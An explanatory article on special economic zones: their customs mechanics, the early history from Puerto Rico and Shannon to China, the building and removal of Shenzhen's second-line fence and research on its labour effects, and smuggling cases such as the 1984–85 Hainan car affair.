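# Special economic zones: how walled-off economic experiments were deliberately opened

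## What is a special economic zone, and what does its boundary hold in?

A special economic zone (SEZ) is a bounded area in which a government applies trade, tax, land or labour rules that differ from those of the rest of the country. Some zones are a few fenced factory sheds next to a port or an airport, while others cover a whole city. UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, part of the UN trade and development body's 2019 investment report, counts nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies, up from 79 zones in 29 economies in 1975. The counts are rough because governments use "free zone", "free port" and "special economic zone" inconsistently. UNCTAD counts a place as a zone if it has a clear perimeter, rules distinct from those of the wider economy, and infrastructure support. An ordinary industrial park has a perimeter and often public roads, but it does not qualify because its tenants pay the same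 duties and taxes as everybody else.

The home economy is the part of the country outside the zone, where the ordinary rules apply. Governments that find nationwide reform too hard often see a zone as the only feasible option, or as a first step. They also build zones because rival countries offer them to the same investors. Some governments also wanted to use a zone as a trial. Chen, in *Change and continuity in special economic zones*, describes the early East Asian zones as containers for market institutions that the national economy was not ready for, and thinks this purpose mattered much more in China than in South Korea or Taiwan.

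Much of the history concerns one form, the export processing zone (EPZ). An EPZ lets firms import inputs duty-free on condition that they export what they make. It can be a place or a legal status that a factory holds wherever it is. Mexico's maquiladoras, the bonded factories of its northern border cities, operate on the same terms.

### How a duty-free input passes through a zone

The founding text of China's first zones, the National People's Congress's *Regulations on Special Economic Zones in Guangdong Province* (1980), has only 26 articles and shows the mechanism clearly. For a firm that wants to make shirts from imported cloth, it works like this:

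1. The firm applies to a provincial committee, which issues a registration certificate and a land use certificate (Article 7).
2. The firm imports cloth and sewing machines and files a customs declaration. It pays no import duty on machinery, spare parts, vehicles, or raw and semi-processed materials (Article 13). For consumer goods the authorities decide case by case.
3. Workers in the zone turn the cloth into shirts.
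4. The firm ships the shirts abroad and files another declaration. The cloth has never entered the home market, so no duty ever falls due.
5. If the firm wants to sell the shirts in the interior of China instead, it needs the committee's approval and must go through the procedures for paying customs duties (Article 9).

Article 9 leaves open whether the duty applies to imported materials or to the finished product. Suppose the national tariff is 50 per cent on both cloth and shirts, and a $10 shirt contains $4 of imported cloth. Duty on the cloth would be $2, the same as a factory elsewhere in the country would pay to import it. Duty on the finished shirt would be $5, as if the zone were a foreign country.

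The same arithmetic shows why zones need guarding. Cloth that costs $4 inside the zone can sell for up to $6 outside it. The tariff creates this price gap between the zone and the home economy, and the gap lasts as long as the tariff does, however closely customs officers police it.

Much of that policing is done through paperwork. Later customs rules for China's development zones, published in English by the law firm Lehman Law, required firms to keep separate account books for duty-free goods. Firms needed customs authorisation to move duty-free equipment out of the zone, sell it or rent it out. They also needed approval to divert bonded goods (goods on which customs has suspended the duty) to the home market. Where licensing applied, they needed an import licence too, so paying the duty was not always enough.

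The export rule did not guarantee exports. Article 9 directs zone firms to sell on the international market, but five years later Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader and the zones' chief patron, conceded in *Special Economic Zones Should Shift Their Economy From A Domestic Orientation* (1985) that the zones had only just begun to turn from the domestic market to the foreign one.

### Two lines, and what they control

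A zone has two boundaries. The first line separates it from the outside world, and in Shenzhen this was the border with Hong Kong. The second line separates it from the home economy. A government that sets up a duty-free zone relaxes controls at the first line and has to guard the second, because goods that entered the zone lightly taxed could otherwise pass easily into the national market.

Nearly every zone controls goods at the second line, but fewer control people. An ordinary EPZ is little more than an industrial park, so its workers can live outside and come in for their shifts. China's zones included housing, schools and shops, so deciding who could enter also meant deciding who could live there. The Guangdong regulations made entry and exit easier for foreigners, overseas Chinese and residents of Hong Kong and Macao. Made in China Journal's *From the Third Front to the Second Line*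 follows some 20,000 army engineers who arrived in Shenzhen between 1979 and 1982, and describes how migrants from the Chinese interior had to cross administrative borders as well as physical ones to fully join the city.

In a country with exchange controls, firms and households cannot freely turn local currency into dollars, but a zone can relax this restriction for investors within its boundary. China's National People's Congress allowed investors to hold accounts at the Bank of China or other approved banks in the zones, and to send after-tax profits abroad under exchange rules specific to the zones. Under Article 17, zone firms that bought Chinese materials were to get preferential prices, based on China's export prices, and to settle in foreign exchange. A sale from an inland mill to a Shenzhen factory was therefore priced and paid for much like an export.

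The boundary also limits where the zones' special rules apply. Article 2 keeps Chinese law in force in the zones except where the regulations provide otherwise, and the exceptions were large for a planned economy: a 15 per cent enterprise income tax, wages fixed by contract, and a right for managers to dismiss workers and for workers to resign. In November 1981, according to the monthly notes *Current Hong Kong-China Economic Developments* (1981), Guangdong's provincial congress passed provisional rules on labour and wages, entry and exit, and enterprise registration for all three of its zones, and on land and administration for Shenzhen alone. Officials enforce this kind of boundary without a checkpoint, by treating a labour contract as valid on one side of the line and not on the other. A rule therefore cannot be smuggled out as cloth can, though another place can copy it.

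A zone's different rules may not benefit everyone. UNCTAD notes that looser regulation in zones has mostly concerned labour, including precarious employment and the discouragement of unions. It adds that standards often slipped even without a formal exemption, because inspectors did not want to disturb investors.

Most zones control only some of these things. They usually have their own customs and tax rules, and in some countries their own rules on land, ownership or employment. The Guangdong zones were unusual in controlling goods, people, foreign exchange and law all at once, which is partly why their boundary had so much to hold in.

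### The zones before Shenzhen

Histories of the modern zone usually start at Shannon, on the west coast of Ireland, in 1959. Transatlantic planes had refuelled at the airport there since the Second World War, but it began to lose business when newer aircraft could fly straight to the European mainland. The authorities extended the airport's duty-free regime, which already covered whiskey and tobacco for passengers, to manufacturing.

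Patrick Neveling, an anthropologist who has studied the archives of several early zones, disputes that Shannon came first. In *The Global Spread of Export Processing Zones* (2017), he traces the beginning to Puerto Rico in 1947, when the island's government offered mainland American manufacturers tax holidays, cheap factory leases and customs-free production. Brendan O'Regan, who ran much of the business at Shannon airport, had visited both Puerto Rico and the free zone at Colón in Panama. The dispute is partly about definitions. Puerto Rico was already inside the American tariff wall, so its goods moved to the mainland without customs barriers, and it had no equivalent of a second line to guard. It came first as a tax and investment regime, but Shannon has a better claim to being the first customs enclosure for factories. However, Cyprus and Malta told the United Nations in 1966 that they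 had had similar regimes since 1959 or earlier.

India planned a zone beside its new port at Kandla as early as 1951. The zone was meant to compete with Karachi, which partition had left in Pakistan, and to give work to refugees in a planned town nearby. It opened in 1965, the first in Asia. An official there told the Pulitzer Center that India was very short of foreign exchange at the time. At its height, Kandla sent many of its products to the Soviet Union. Maruschke (2017), in *Zones of reterritorialization*, argues that India's early zones developed independently of the model international agencies were promoting, and took on some of its features only by the 1980s.

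Taiwan later set up a zone in Kaohsiung harbour. Neveling dates its founding to 1965, while other accounts use its opening in 1966. South Korea's zone at Masan dates from 1970. Both economies had cheap labour, few raw materials and small home markets, and both attracted American, European and Japanese firms that were then looking for cheaper places to assemble goods.

The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) turned these scattered ventures into a standard product. Its export promotion group surveyed the world's zones in 1970, ran a training workshop at Shannon in 1972, and in 1976 published a handbook by a Shannon entrepreneur, Tom Kelleher, with organisation charts and a model law. Arthur (2017), in *A tiny Irish town and China's rise to superpower status*, quotes Neveling's finding that many national EPZ laws "strikingly resemble its suggestions".

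The four zones China set up in 1980, at Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shantou in Guangdong province and Xiamen in Fujian, were much larger. Shenzhen alone covered 327.5 square kilometres. Their declared purpose was also different. *Export processing zones in historical perspective*, training material from the International Labour Organization's centre in Turin, describes them as a controlled experiment with market economics, which the government might extend to other parts of the country if it saw fit.

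### Was Shenzhen modelled on Shannon?

Journalists and officials often say that China modelled its special economic zones on Shannon. *Inspiring the founding of Shenzhen* (Wang, 2018), a China Daily article, says China opened its four zones "based on the Shannon model". A Guardian story, which also appears as the Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Shannon* (2016), presents Premier Wen Jiabao's 2005 visit to the town as something close to a pilgrimage. These accounts trace the link to Jiang Zemin, later China's president, who trained at Shannon as a trade official.

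The dates do not fit well with the claim that the study tour to Shannon led to China's zones. China's legislature approved the Guangdong regulations on 26 August 1980, and according to Our China Story (2024), Jiang presented them that day. In *China's forty-year industrial park journey*, Zhao, a UNIDO coordinator with no motive to play down the agency's part, dates the tour that took the first Chinese delegation to Shannon to September 1980. Neveling puts Jiang's training later still, in 1981. Yue, Wang and Zheng (2019), in *UNIDO's contribution to the development of Special Economic Zones and Industrial Parks*, write that China established the zones on the basis of the delegation's report, which cannot be right if the tour began after the vote. The delegation also visited Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore and Sri Lanka, so even a tour before the vote would have offered more than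 one model.

Neveling thinks the connection between Shannon and the Chinese zones is somewhat overstated, because Chinese plans went back to 1977, but still sees Shannon's features in them: a flat 15 per cent corporate tax in place of tax waivers, and a local authority whose powers reached beyond the factories to the workers' settlements. However, the 15 per cent rate was already in the August text, along with concessions for early, large or high-technology investors and possible exemptions for reinvested profits. Chinese officials may well have known of Shannon before they saw it, because UNIDO's handbook circulated widely. The zone also had domestic roots, and *Leveraging Liminality* (2021) traces Mao-era prototypes of it in Bao'an, the county that became Shenzhen.

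Shannon's fame probably owes more to its training courses than to its factories. Neveling's *A Global History of the Political Economy of Special Economic Zones* describes Shannon as a small and fairly unsuccessful zone, and Kaohsiung as the best organised of its time. UNIDO had planned to train foreign officials at Kaohsiung, but after the People's Republic took China's seat at the United Nations and Taiwan left, O'Regan offered Shannon instead. Shannon seems to have been one influence on the later rules of the Chinese zones rather than their blueprint.

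### Four things that "opening" can mean

People who say that a zone "opened up" a country may mean any of four events, and a country can go through one without the others.

Leakage is the unauthorized movement of goods, money or people across the second line. If a zone factory imports a truck duty-free and then quietly sells it inland, the truck has leaked, even though the law has not changed.

In replication, a government creates more zones under the same rules and keeps a boundary around each. China began adding economic and technological development zones in 1984, and China Policy's *lexicon of national-level zones* lists 219 by the end of 2017. A country can create many such zones and still have an ordinary tariff everywhere else.

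Extension means that the government applies a zone's rules to the home economy, so that the boundary loses its purpose. It can happen one rule at a time. Labour contracts and wage reforms, according to *China's Special Economic Zones and Open Coastal Cities*, were first tried in the zones and then became part of China's wider reforms. UNIDO's own doctrine, as Yue and colleagues set it out, treats zones as a temporary solution on the way to a duty-free regime for exporters nationwide. A zone that lasts without any such effect on the rules outside is an enclave. (UNCTAD uses the word for a zone with few local suppliers, which is a separate matter: a factory could buy all its buttons next door and leave the national tariff exactly where it was.)

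Last, a government can take down the physical boundary, as China eventually did with Shenzhen's inner fence. It may do so long after extending the zone's rules has made the fence pointless, or while some rules still differ on either side.

Leakage requires only a price gap and somebody willing to exploit it, whereas replication, extension and removal require a government decision. The history of the zones is largely about when governments made those decisions.

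## How was Shenzhen fenced off, and how did the fence come down?

Shenzhen's second line came fully into operation almost six years after China created the zone in August 1980. A 1981 conference on the Guangdong and Fujian zones called for a dividing line as soon as possible, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approved one in June 1982. Guards began trial checks on 1 August 1984, and the full system took effect on 1 April 1986. These dates come from Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Construction of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone control line* (2022), a short history based on the city's archives.

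### Building the fence

The State Council decided against relying on natural barriers, so workers fenced the whole 84.6 kilometres, from Mirs Bay in the east to the shore at Nantou in the west. Made in China Journal recounts that demobilised army engineers hauled railings weighing 700 to 800 kilograms uphill. EyeShenzhen's *State Council oks removal of special economic zone control line* (2018) describes wire netting three metres high and a narrow patrol road paved with granite. The builders also laid lighting, power and communication lines. The finished fence had 17 checkpoints, and 23 gates for people who farmed land on the other side. In 1992 and 1993, more than a decade after the zone began, the authorities replaced eight kilometres of wire with steel mesh and added 15 kilometres of foundation wall.

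The fence was meant to protect the zone's tariff and tax regime and to control the movement of people towards Hong Kong. Bao'an county had been best known as a gateway for illegal migration to the colony, and young men kept leaving after the zone opened. Police at the second line could stop would-be emigrants before they got near the border.

The Ministry of Public Security's *Measures for the Administration of Border Management Area Passes* (1999) classed the Shenzhen and Zhuhai zones as part of China's border management area, so a visitor from the interior needed the same pass as for a district on any other land border. Tariff reform could not have made this second kind of control redundant, because it did not depend on a price gap.

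### How a worker and a truckload crossed

Suppose that in 1987 a factory in Luohu, inside the fence, wanted to hire a woman from rural Hunan. Gu, Hu and Li (2026), in *The Spatial Effects of Labor Mobility Restrictions*, and Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Remembering the Shenzhen frontier permit?* (2022) describe the procedures she would have faced:

1. The factory gave her an introduction letter.
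2. She took the letter to the public security bureau in her home county and applied for a border pass, which had to name the Shenzhen zone as her destination. The pass generally lasted less than a year.
3. She travelled to one of the designated road checkpoints, because buses could not cross anywhere else.
4. She got off the bus with the other passengers, walked through a hall where police inspected her pass, and got back on. Police checked the driver separately. If she had no pass, they turned her back.
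5. Once she had started work, she needed a temporary residence card or a valid border pass every time she came back into the zone.

Migrants who lived in factory dormitories inside the zone went through the checks only occasionally, but people who lived outside the fence and worked inside it went through them every working day.

Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Detailed Rules for the Implementation of Rules on the Administration of People's Travel* (1999) cover farmers and cyclists who crossed the line, and the penalties for evading it. Farmers carried a special certificate and could use only their designated gate, during hours that the guards set. Cyclists had their own lane and could carry out zone goods only in quantities for personal use. The rules also banned people from tying draught animals to the fence. Anyone who climbed the wire or dug a tunnel under it faced a fine of 500 yuan.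 The fine for carrying a forged pass was 200 yuan, halved for anyone who gave the police a good lead on the forger. Drivers who hid passengers without papers were fined 1,000 yuan for each passenger.

Freight came under separate rules, the General Administration of Customs' *Provisions on Control over Goods* (1986), which took effect on the same day as the full controls. The 1980 regulations had left open whether a zone firm selling shirts to the interior owed duty on the imported cloth or on the finished shirts. Under the 1986 rules, it normally owed duty on the cloth. But if the firm could not clearly state the type, quantity and value of the imported materials, customs charged duty as if the whole shirt had been imported.

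To truck 1,000 of the $10 shirts from the earlier example inland, a firm first needed approval to sell them there. It then submitted the approval, any licences and a declaration form for goods going from a zone to the interior. Each shirt contained $4 of imported cloth and the tariff was still 50 per cent, so the firm owed $2,000 in duty with good records and $5,000 with muddled ones. At the checkpoint, the driver had to use the lane for loaded trucks. Under the city's travel rules, taking the other lane counted as declaring to customs that the truck was empty. Customs officers checked the shirts and released them.

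The customs provisions banned firms from reselling imported goods, such as cloth, inland unless the state made an exception. Zone firms had to report regularly on how they had used, sold and stored their imports, so officers did not have to rely on searching trucks to find missing goods. Customs could also station staff inside a factory, which had to provide them with free office space.

### The controls lapsed before the fence came down

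The government loosened the controls on people first. In 2003 it let mainland residents apply for a one-year border pass with only an identity card, no longer requiring the factory's introduction letter. It also exempted some groups from the pass and dropped some vehicle certificates and fees. Gu and colleagues report that from 2005 ordinary travellers could in practice enter with an identity card. EyeShenzhen dates the end of the permit checks to after the zone's enlargement in 2010. The accounts may differ because the checks were relaxed before the law changed. The ministry's national rules on border passes still listed the Shenzhen zone as a border area after their amendment in 2014.

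In January 2008 the State Council repealed the zones' 1986 customs provisions, on the grounds that the national Customs Law and tariff regulations had replaced them. A national tax law that took effect the same year began to phase out the zones' lower tax rate.

On 1 July 2010 the State Council enlarged the special economic zone to cover the whole city, making it nearly five times its original size, according to Yicai Global. It gave three reasons: the two sides of the fence had developed unevenly, the old zone was short of space, and it was hard to govern one city under two legal regimes. The fence now ran through the middle of the zone and no longer marked a legal boundary, but the government kept it for the time being.

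By then its main effect was on traffic. In 2013 the 16 land checkpoints handled more than 1.1 million vehicle crossings and 5 million person crossings a day. Gu and colleagues report that locals described the Meilin checkpoint as a place that "even heroes found hard to pass". The city government had studied the fence in 2012 and recommended abolishing it as soon as possible. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Cancellation of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone control line* (2022) explains that the main checkpoints had become bottlenecks and that a strip of closed land through the city made it harder to plan roads, utilities and bus routes.

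Yicai Global reports that the authorities moved all the checkpoint officers and soldiers to other border posts in 2014. Demolition took years and was uneven. In *ghosts of the second line*, a post on her blog Shenzhen Noted, the anthropologist Mary Ann O'Donnell describes crossing at Buji after workers had cleared part of the checkpoint for a metro station. Cars were still lining up to pass through the remaining booths. Further west, she found a makeshift tent settlement on top of the old wall and an oil company's depot in part of the former border strip.

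The State Council approved the abolition of the line on 6 January 2018 and published the decision nine days later. The barrier itself had been gone for two years, according to Leng's South China Morning Post report, *Bring down that wall*. The government's summary, *Govt to remove borders of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2018), says the aim was to integrate the region's development, and lists better transport, planning, environmental protection and public services as the next tasks. It also calls for stronger controls at the boundary with Hong Kong. Officials had already dismantled the special tariff and tax regime that the fence protected. They still wanted to control movement to Hong Kong, which was the fence's other purpose, but left that to the first line.

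The formal abolition in 2018 is poor evidence of when or why China extended the zone's rules to the rest of the country. The decision was about running a city of many millions of people, and it came a decade after the customs provisions once enforced at the checkpoints were repealed.

### What the fence did to firms and jobs

A boundary that stops duty-free cloth from leaving a zone can also keep workers out. Gu and colleagues, economists in Shenzhen, measured this effect in a working paper released in May 2026 and still marked as a preliminary draft. They asked whether firms had avoided the zone's side of the fence despite its lower taxes and duty-free inputs.

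The old zone contained the city centre and bordered Hong Kong, so simply comparing the two sides would be misleading. Gu and colleagues therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden change at a boundary. Two plots of land a few hundred metres apart, on opposite sides of the fence, should be about equally far from the port and the city centre. If many more firms located just outside the fence than just inside it, the fence is a likely explanation.

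In practice they divided Shenzhen into 7,550 squares, mostly 500 metres across, and placed about 5.5 million firm registrations from 1970 to 2020 on this grid. They then fitted one smooth curve for firm numbers on each side of the fence and measured the gap where the two curves met it. In simplified form, the equation is:

log(new firms) = a + b × Outside + f(distance to fence) + c × ruggedness + year effect

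"Outside" is 1 for squares outside the original zone and 0 for squares inside it. The function f allows the number of firms to rise or fall gradually with distance, so b measures only the sudden jump at the fence. The main estimate uses squares within 10 kilometres of the line.

New firms were most common deep inside the zone, around the electronics district of Huaqiang North. Their numbers fell towards the fence, jumped just outside it, and then fell again. The main estimate is that there were roughly 19 per cent more new firms just outside the fence than just inside (b = 0.172). The direction of this result is more certain than its size, since simpler curves raise the estimate to 35 or 66 per cent (b = 0.301 or 0.506).

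For jobs and existing firms, Gu and colleagues used three economic censuses. The percentages below are approximate conversions of their estimates.

| Census year | Jobs: estimate | More jobs just outside | Firms: estimate | More firms just outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.656 | 93% | 0.185 | 20% |
| 2008 | 0.649 | 91% | 0.406 | 50% |
| 2013 | 0.784 | 119% | 0.580 | 79% |

All six estimates are statistically significant, but they come from curves fitted to the whole city rather than to a band around the fence, so they are less of a like-for-like comparison than the 10-kilometre result. The growth in the gap between firms is also hard to interpret because the 2004 census covered only manufacturers, while the later two sampled all industries.

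Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to access to labour. A factory just outside the fence could hire from the large population nearby, while one just inside had to find workers who held passes and would put up with the checkpoints. The jump was about 7 per cent in labour-intensive industries and 3 per cent in capital-intensive ones, which fits this explanation, but both estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance.

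In a second test, Gu and colleagues used phone location data from November 2024 to compare commuting between pairs of places with similar driving times. Between 15 and 30 per cent fewer people made the commute where the fence had once separated home from workplace, depending on the statistical method. The old line evidently still divides the city's labour market, but these data cannot show how much the passes deterred commuters in the 1980s and 1990s.

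The draft also tests several other explanations:

- **Hills.** Parts of the fence followed mountain ranges, which might have kept firms away. The jump was larger in the flat west of the city than in the mountainous east.
- **Land.** The side just outside the fence did not have more industrial land. It had slightly less.
- **Industrial policy.** In 1994 the city stopped approving new processing-trade projects inside the zone (factories that assemble imported inputs for export) and told existing ones to move out. Firms of this kind that had registered earlier were already more likely to be outside.
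- **Chance.** Imaginary fences two kilometres north and south of the real one produced no significant jump.
- **District borders.** The fence partly followed district boundaries, so Gu and colleagues looked for jumps at eight others. Most showed none, but two had clear jumps that were larger than the 0.172 at the fence.

The district result raises the most doubt about the study, because it suggests that ordinary local boundaries in Shenzhen can sometimes produce gaps of this size. Housing policy may also complicate the findings. O'Donnell notes that from 1995 anyone who bought a home outside the second line could get three Shenzhen household registrations, which give access to local public services. Developers responded by building next to the Buji and Meilin checkpoints, where buyers could register and still get to work easily. This would have increased the number of workers just outside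 the fence, as the labour explanation requires, but the housing incentive would have been part of the cause, along with the checks.

The gap in new firms persisted after 2010 and still appears in the final years of the registration data, which end in 2020. Gu and colleagues attribute this to clustering, in which new firms are drawn to places where suppliers, workers and customers have already gathered. They found no difference in productivity, sales or profits between firms on either side of the line, so the fence does not seem to have separated strong firms from weak ones.

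Finally, they modelled the effect of restoring the fence in 2024, when Shenzhen had about 18 million people. In the model, people choose where to live and work by weighing wages, rents and travel time. Anyone crossing the fence must detour to a checkpoint and wait there for up to 30 minutes. With a 30-minute wait, the city's population falls by 7.7 per cent, or about 1.4 million people. Most of the harm to employment falls on the old zone, which the fence was built to protect. Jobs there fall by 17.8 per cent, against 3.2 per cent outside it, and wages there rise by 8.6 per cent as firms compete for fewer workers.

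These figures do not measure the fence's historical effect. The model describes a modern city with far more commuters, takes its assumptions about the strength of clustering from research on Berlin, and leaves out the fence's role in protecting tariff revenue. It does help separate the effect of checking people from the effect of having so few crossings. Even with no waiting time, detours reduce the population by 5 per cent, about two-thirds of the full effect. A fence with the same few gates that inspected only goods would not have required border passes, but on these estimates it would still have done much of the damage.

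## What was smuggled across zone borders, and how did governments respond?

Smugglers could profit from the price gap between a zone and the home economy only if getting goods across the second line cost them less than the gap was worth. For a single item, a smuggler's profit is roughly:

profit = home price − zone price − cost of crossing − expected penalty

The home price is what a buyer pays in the home economy, and the zone price is what the same item costs in the zone, where no duty applies. The cost of crossing includes transport, forged papers and bribes. The expected penalty is the smuggler's chance of being caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Fences and patrols can raise the cost of crossing and the expected penalty. The two prices depend on the country's tariffs and import quotas.

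### What a duty-free car was worth

Cars are a good example because China taxed them so heavily in the mid-1980s. JPRS's *China Report* (1986), a US government translation of a Chinese State Council bulletin, gives the rates for July 1985. The tariff on a small car was 120 per cent if it came from a country with a trade agreement with China, and 150 per cent otherwise. That month the government added an 80 per cent "regulatory" import tax.

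The table uses the 120 per cent tariff and compares a smuggler's profit with and without the new tax. Only the tax rates are documented. The $10,000 import price, the cost of crossing, the fine, the 10 per cent chance of capture and the zone importer's exemption from both taxes are assumptions. A smuggler who is caught loses the car and pays a $10,000 fine.

| | Tariff only | Tariff and regulatory tax |
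|---|---|---|
| Home price, all taxes paid | $22,000 | $30,000 |
| Zone price | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of crossing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected penalty | $3,200 | $4,000 |
| Profit per car | $7,800 | $15,000 |
| Capture rate that wipes out the profit | 34% | 48% |

The new tax nearly doubles the profit and raises the share of cars that officers would have to catch to make the trade unprofitable from about a third to nearly half. Light trucks carried a 50 per cent tariff and a 50 per cent regulatory tax, so a $10,000 truck offered half the price gap of a car.

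The real profit could be higher. If quotas or a shortage of foreign currency kept legal imports out, a car could sell for more than its duty-paid price. If the officials who approved the imports also sold the cars, the expected penalty could be close to zero. Both conditions seem to have held in the largest known case of leakage from China's early zones, on the island of Hainan.

### The Hainan car affair

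Hainan is a tropical island off China's south coast, slightly larger than Belgium. In 1984 it had 5.9 million people, belonged to Guangdong province and lived mainly from farming, especially rubber. It was not yet formally a special economic zone, but Funke (1986), in *Das Sonderverwaltungsgebiet Hainan*, found that its rules were very close to those of the four zones, including the same taxes for foreign investors. One difference was that the island's government needed outside approval for foreign-funded projects worth US$5 million or more.

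The import privileges applied to Hainan's government and trading organisations as well as to foreign investors. They came from a provincial decision in 1981, which the State Council and the Communist Party's Central Committee confirmed and widened in 1983. Hainan could approve its own imports of equipment and materials for farms and factories, and paid no duty on them. It could also keep the foreign currency it earned from tourism and from exports above its state quotas, and spend it on scarce consumer goods for local people and visitors.

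Hainan could import consumer goods, including 17 products whose import the state controlled. Most other consumer goods were taxed at half the usual rate. The 17 controlled products did not get this discount, but permission to import them at all was a valuable privilege. In return, the 1983 rules banned Hainan from passing either kind of import on to other regions.

In August 1984, Beijing Review's *Hainan* (1984) was still promoting the island's preferential policies and natural resources to investors from Hong Kong, Macao and abroad. By then the island's own organisations were using the privileges on a scale out of proportion to its economy. According to a confidential paper in the British Foreign Office file *Relations between Hong Kong and China 1985* (1985), Hainan imported vehicles worth US$1.5 billion between January 1984 and March 1985, about 43 times its original foreign exchange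 quota, which implies a quota of about $35 million. Funke's figures suggest that the island could not have earned the rest itself, since exports through its main port came to about $40 million in 1984 and about 3,500 of its 43,000 tourists that year were foreigners.

The extra currency reportedly came from other local authorities, through deals that were not wholly legal. Reforms had recently let local governments keep more of their foreign currency and spend it more freely. Hainan could import cars but had few dollars, so its organisations could use dollars from inland authorities that had no right to import cars. They could then buy cars cheaply and resell them on the mainland at a large profit.

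The cars still had to cross the strait to the mainland. Funke reports that the People's Liberation Army took over the sea transport and became a competitive smuggler. He puts the value of the goods resold on the mainland at about 3 billion yuan, or very roughly $1 billion at the official exchange rate. Besides luxury cars, the island had imported televisions and video recorders. The island prospered as never before in 1984, but the rest of the country paid for it in scarce foreign currency.

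#### How many cars?

Accounts of the affair usually mention 89,000 vehicles but do not always specify whether Hainan had approved, bought or landed them. Michalk's article on the island's development cites a source alleging that racketeers had bought 2.86 million televisions, 252,000 video recorders and more than 89,000 cars for over $1.5 billion in total. The British file gives the same sum for vehicles alone.

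Prices do not show whether the $1.5 billion bought only the 89,000 vehicles or the electronics too. If it all went on vehicles, they cost about $16,900 each. If it also paid for the electronics, at an assumed $100 for a television and $300 for a recorder, the vehicles cost about $12,800 each. Either price is believable for the time.

The figure of 2.86 million televisions is nearly one for every two people on the island, so it is more plausibly the number of sets permitted than the number that arrived. The figure of 89,000 vehicles also counts approvals for import, according to Chinese accounts of the official investigation, which report that about 79,000 had arrived in Hainan by early March 1985. An unknown share of those never reached the mainland, because the central government stepped in while the trade was still going on.

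#### Had Beijing allowed it?

In 1984 a Hainan official said that the highest level of government had permitted the island to resell imports at a profit anywhere on the mainland. The profits were to pay for the island's development, so that it would no longer need grants from the Ministry of Finance. By this account, the surge in car imports was the inevitable result of a policy of getting rich quickly. But the first secretary of the party in Guangdong called the profits illegal.

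The written rules support the first secretary, since they clearly banned resale outside the island. But the official's defence has some basis. Funke describes official statements of the time as contradicting one another, at least temporarily, which gave the imports some justification. Much of the buying may well have been lawful, at least where Hainan used its own foreign currency. Sending the cars to the mainland clearly broke the rules, and by then the island's leaders, its trading organisations and the army units that shipped the goods all stood to gain from it.

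### Beijing tightened the rules

The central government dismissed Lei Yu, who headed Hainan's administration. Michalk adds that it prosecuted officials and strictly limited funds for joint ventures and technology imports. It also took national measures, some of them months before investigators made their findings public at the end of July 1985:

- **March:** a broad revision of the tariff raised duties on vehicles, colour televisions, video recorders and computers.
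- **April:** with few exceptions, Chinese trading enterprises had to freeze their foreign exchange accounts for three months, while officials worked out which money came from authorised allocations and which from the black market.
- **July:** the regulatory tax took effect on top of the tariff, at 80 per cent for small cars, 70 per cent for video recorders and 20 per cent for motorcycles.

*Relations between Hong Kong and China 1985* records two more changes. The Bank of China began to take months instead of weeks to process letters of credit, the bank guarantees that let importers buy abroad. Enterprises in the special economic zones had been able to keep up to 70 per cent of their foreign exchange earnings and hand the rest to Beijing, but the government cut their share to 30 per cent. The zones' factories thus bore some of the consequences of a trade that had centred on Hainan.

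Hainan was only one reason for these measures. China's foreign exchange reserves fell from $14.4 billion at the end of 1984 to $10.85 billion six months later, as local governments across the country bought foreign goods. Hainan and the four zones together accounted for $1.4 billion of the $6.41 billion trade deficit in the first half of 1985, or a little over a fifth. Their imports were a large and embarrassing part of the problem, but Beijing would probably have had to restrict imports even if no cars had left Hainan.

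The measures also disrupted trade at the first line. From March 1985, China refused entry at very short notice to some televisions, cassette recorders and office machines from Hong Kong, and reportedly to many vehicles. Hong Kong traders sold much of the unsold stock at home, which pushed prices down there. That summer Beijing scaled back its plans for the open coastal cities, and Deng Xiaoping, until then an enthusiastic supporter of the zones, began to call them an experiment.

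### Smuggling by outsiders and abuse by officials

Hainan's cars entered China openly, with permits, and the officials in charge of applying the rules broke them. People with no official position can also smuggle goods across a zone's border, by evading or deceiving officers. Governments need different remedies for the two problems. Faster patrol boats may help against outsiders, but they are of little use if the smuggled cargo belongs to an officer's superior.

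Shenzhen's early leakage was smaller and more scattered. In the early 1980s, vehicles from Hong Kong entered Guangdong duty-free mainly as gifts to relatives and friends or for use by joint ventures in the Shenzhen zone. British officials in Hong Kong thought many were probably then sold and resold for profit. The second line was not yet fully guarded, and a resold car with genuine import papers would have been hard to tell from one still with its rightful owner. The city's later rules on used cars allowed the sale of duty-free vehicles that zone organisations had imported for their own use, provided that customs had approved the transfer.

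Hong Kong was the natural base for outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *Hong Kong* describes the trade after China had again tightened its quotas and raised its tariffs, to 100 per cent on televisions and 150 per cent on video recorders. Every night the police saw 20 to 30 speedboats crossing the colony's north-eastern waters at up to 70 knots, while most police boats could reach only 25. Smugglers used empty boats as decoys and listened to police radio. Officers once found a new Mercedes sealed in a huge rubber bag at a landing place, and believed the smugglers had planned to inflate the bag and tow it out to sea.

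Stiffer laws and more patrols still had some effect. In three months, the Hong Kong authorities seized 5,650 televisions and 1,513 video recorders, and the total haul was nearly ten times that of the previous six months. The regional police commander nevertheless said, "We can't make a dent in the problem."

Smugglers could also get vehicles into China without passing through a special economic zone. According to International Enforcement Law Reporter's *Smuggling Cars from Hong Kong to China* (1992), traders shipped cars and trucks from Hong Kong to Quang Ninh in northern Vietnam and had them driven over the land border into China. Chinese forces seized nearly 20 ships on this route in a few months. China's high tariff made the trade worthwhile, and a better-guarded second line at Shenzhen would not have stopped it.

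Outsiders often had help. In one Hong Kong police operation, undercover officers caught five armed Chinese soldiers waiting offshore to collect five Mercedes cars. Chinese patrol boats then surrounded the officers and detained two undercover agents and five seamen. China eventually returned the men but kept the cars.

#### The Yuanhua case in Xiamen

Smugglers and officials worked together most extensively in Xiamen, one of the four original zones. Time magazine reported in 2000 that hundreds of investigators were still in the city and had detained the chief of police, the head of customs and dozens of other officials. The investigators said that a network around the businessman Lai Changxing and his Yuanhua group of companies had smuggled nearly $10 billion worth of oil, cars, mobile phones, cigarettes and other goods into China.

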